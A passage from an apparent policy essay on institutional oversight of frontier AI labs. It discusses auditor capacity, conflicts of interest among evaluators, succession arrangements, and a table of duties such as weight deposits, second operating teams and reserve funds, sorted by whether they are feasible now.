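The number of auditors also matters. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says the security specialist Jacob Krell in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. His objection applies more to a general audit than to these seven duties, several of which can be checked with a yes-or-no test. Six people could probably confirm that a deposit had arrived and that the reserve fund had enough money, but they would struggle to check a year of records as well.

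Some evaluators also have business ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators signed an open letter against such ties. Succession creates another conflict of interest, because an evaluator who has learned to run the system could be a candidate to take it over. The mandate should bar anyone who certifies a breach from becoming or working for the successor.

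The existing evaluators are therefore good people to start with, but they need a different contract. The companies now choose them and set the terms, and no law requires either company to keep them. An incumbent that expected to lose its mandate could end the arrangement when the appointing body most needed it. The appointing body should hire the checkers itself, pay them from a levy on the trustee and give them a right of access that the trustee cannot withdraw. It should also tell them what to test. Khan notes that the audits in OpenAI's plan would test a developer against its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Alternatively, a government could do the checking. Khan thinks this could be quicker and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading developers.

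### What could be required now

An appointing body could introduce some of these duties with existing contracts and staff, but others depend on organisations that do not exist yet. Every duty also has a version that would do more harm than good.

| Duty | Possible now | Needs a new institution | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside records | Regular filings with a custodian | Legal protection for candid records | Publishing the whole file |
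| Yearly assessment | Ratings, plans and interviews | None | Circulating the names widely |
| Weights and code | No deletion without consent, with proof of retention | A split-key deposit, with independent holders and a tribunal | Unencrypted copies with an ordinary commercial agent |
| Second team | Choosing candidates and training them on older models | A permanent operator with its own computers | A team that learns to train more powerful models |
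| Rehearsals | A rebuild by the trustee's employees who did not build the system | A full rehearsal by the second team | A first rehearsal with a dangerous model connected to the internet |
| Staff terms | Protected pay and bonuses for staying | None | Penalties for anyone who leaves |
| Reserve fund | Enough for a short period of reduced service | A public guarantee for longer periods | A reserve that covers all the trustee's commitments |

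The first requirements could therefore be records, the yearly assessment, staff terms, a small reserve and proof that the trustee still has its weights. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask the directors they appoint to adopt these measures without waiting for a law.

A mandate should require the outside deposit, the second team and full rehearsals only once the institutions they need exist. Khan criticises OpenAI's plan for assuming that assessors and test methods will be ready when the law needs them, and an appointing body could make the same mistake when writing a mandate. If it demanded an outside copy of the weights before it had trustworthy key holders and a team able to run the model, it would create a theft risk before any successor could use the copy.
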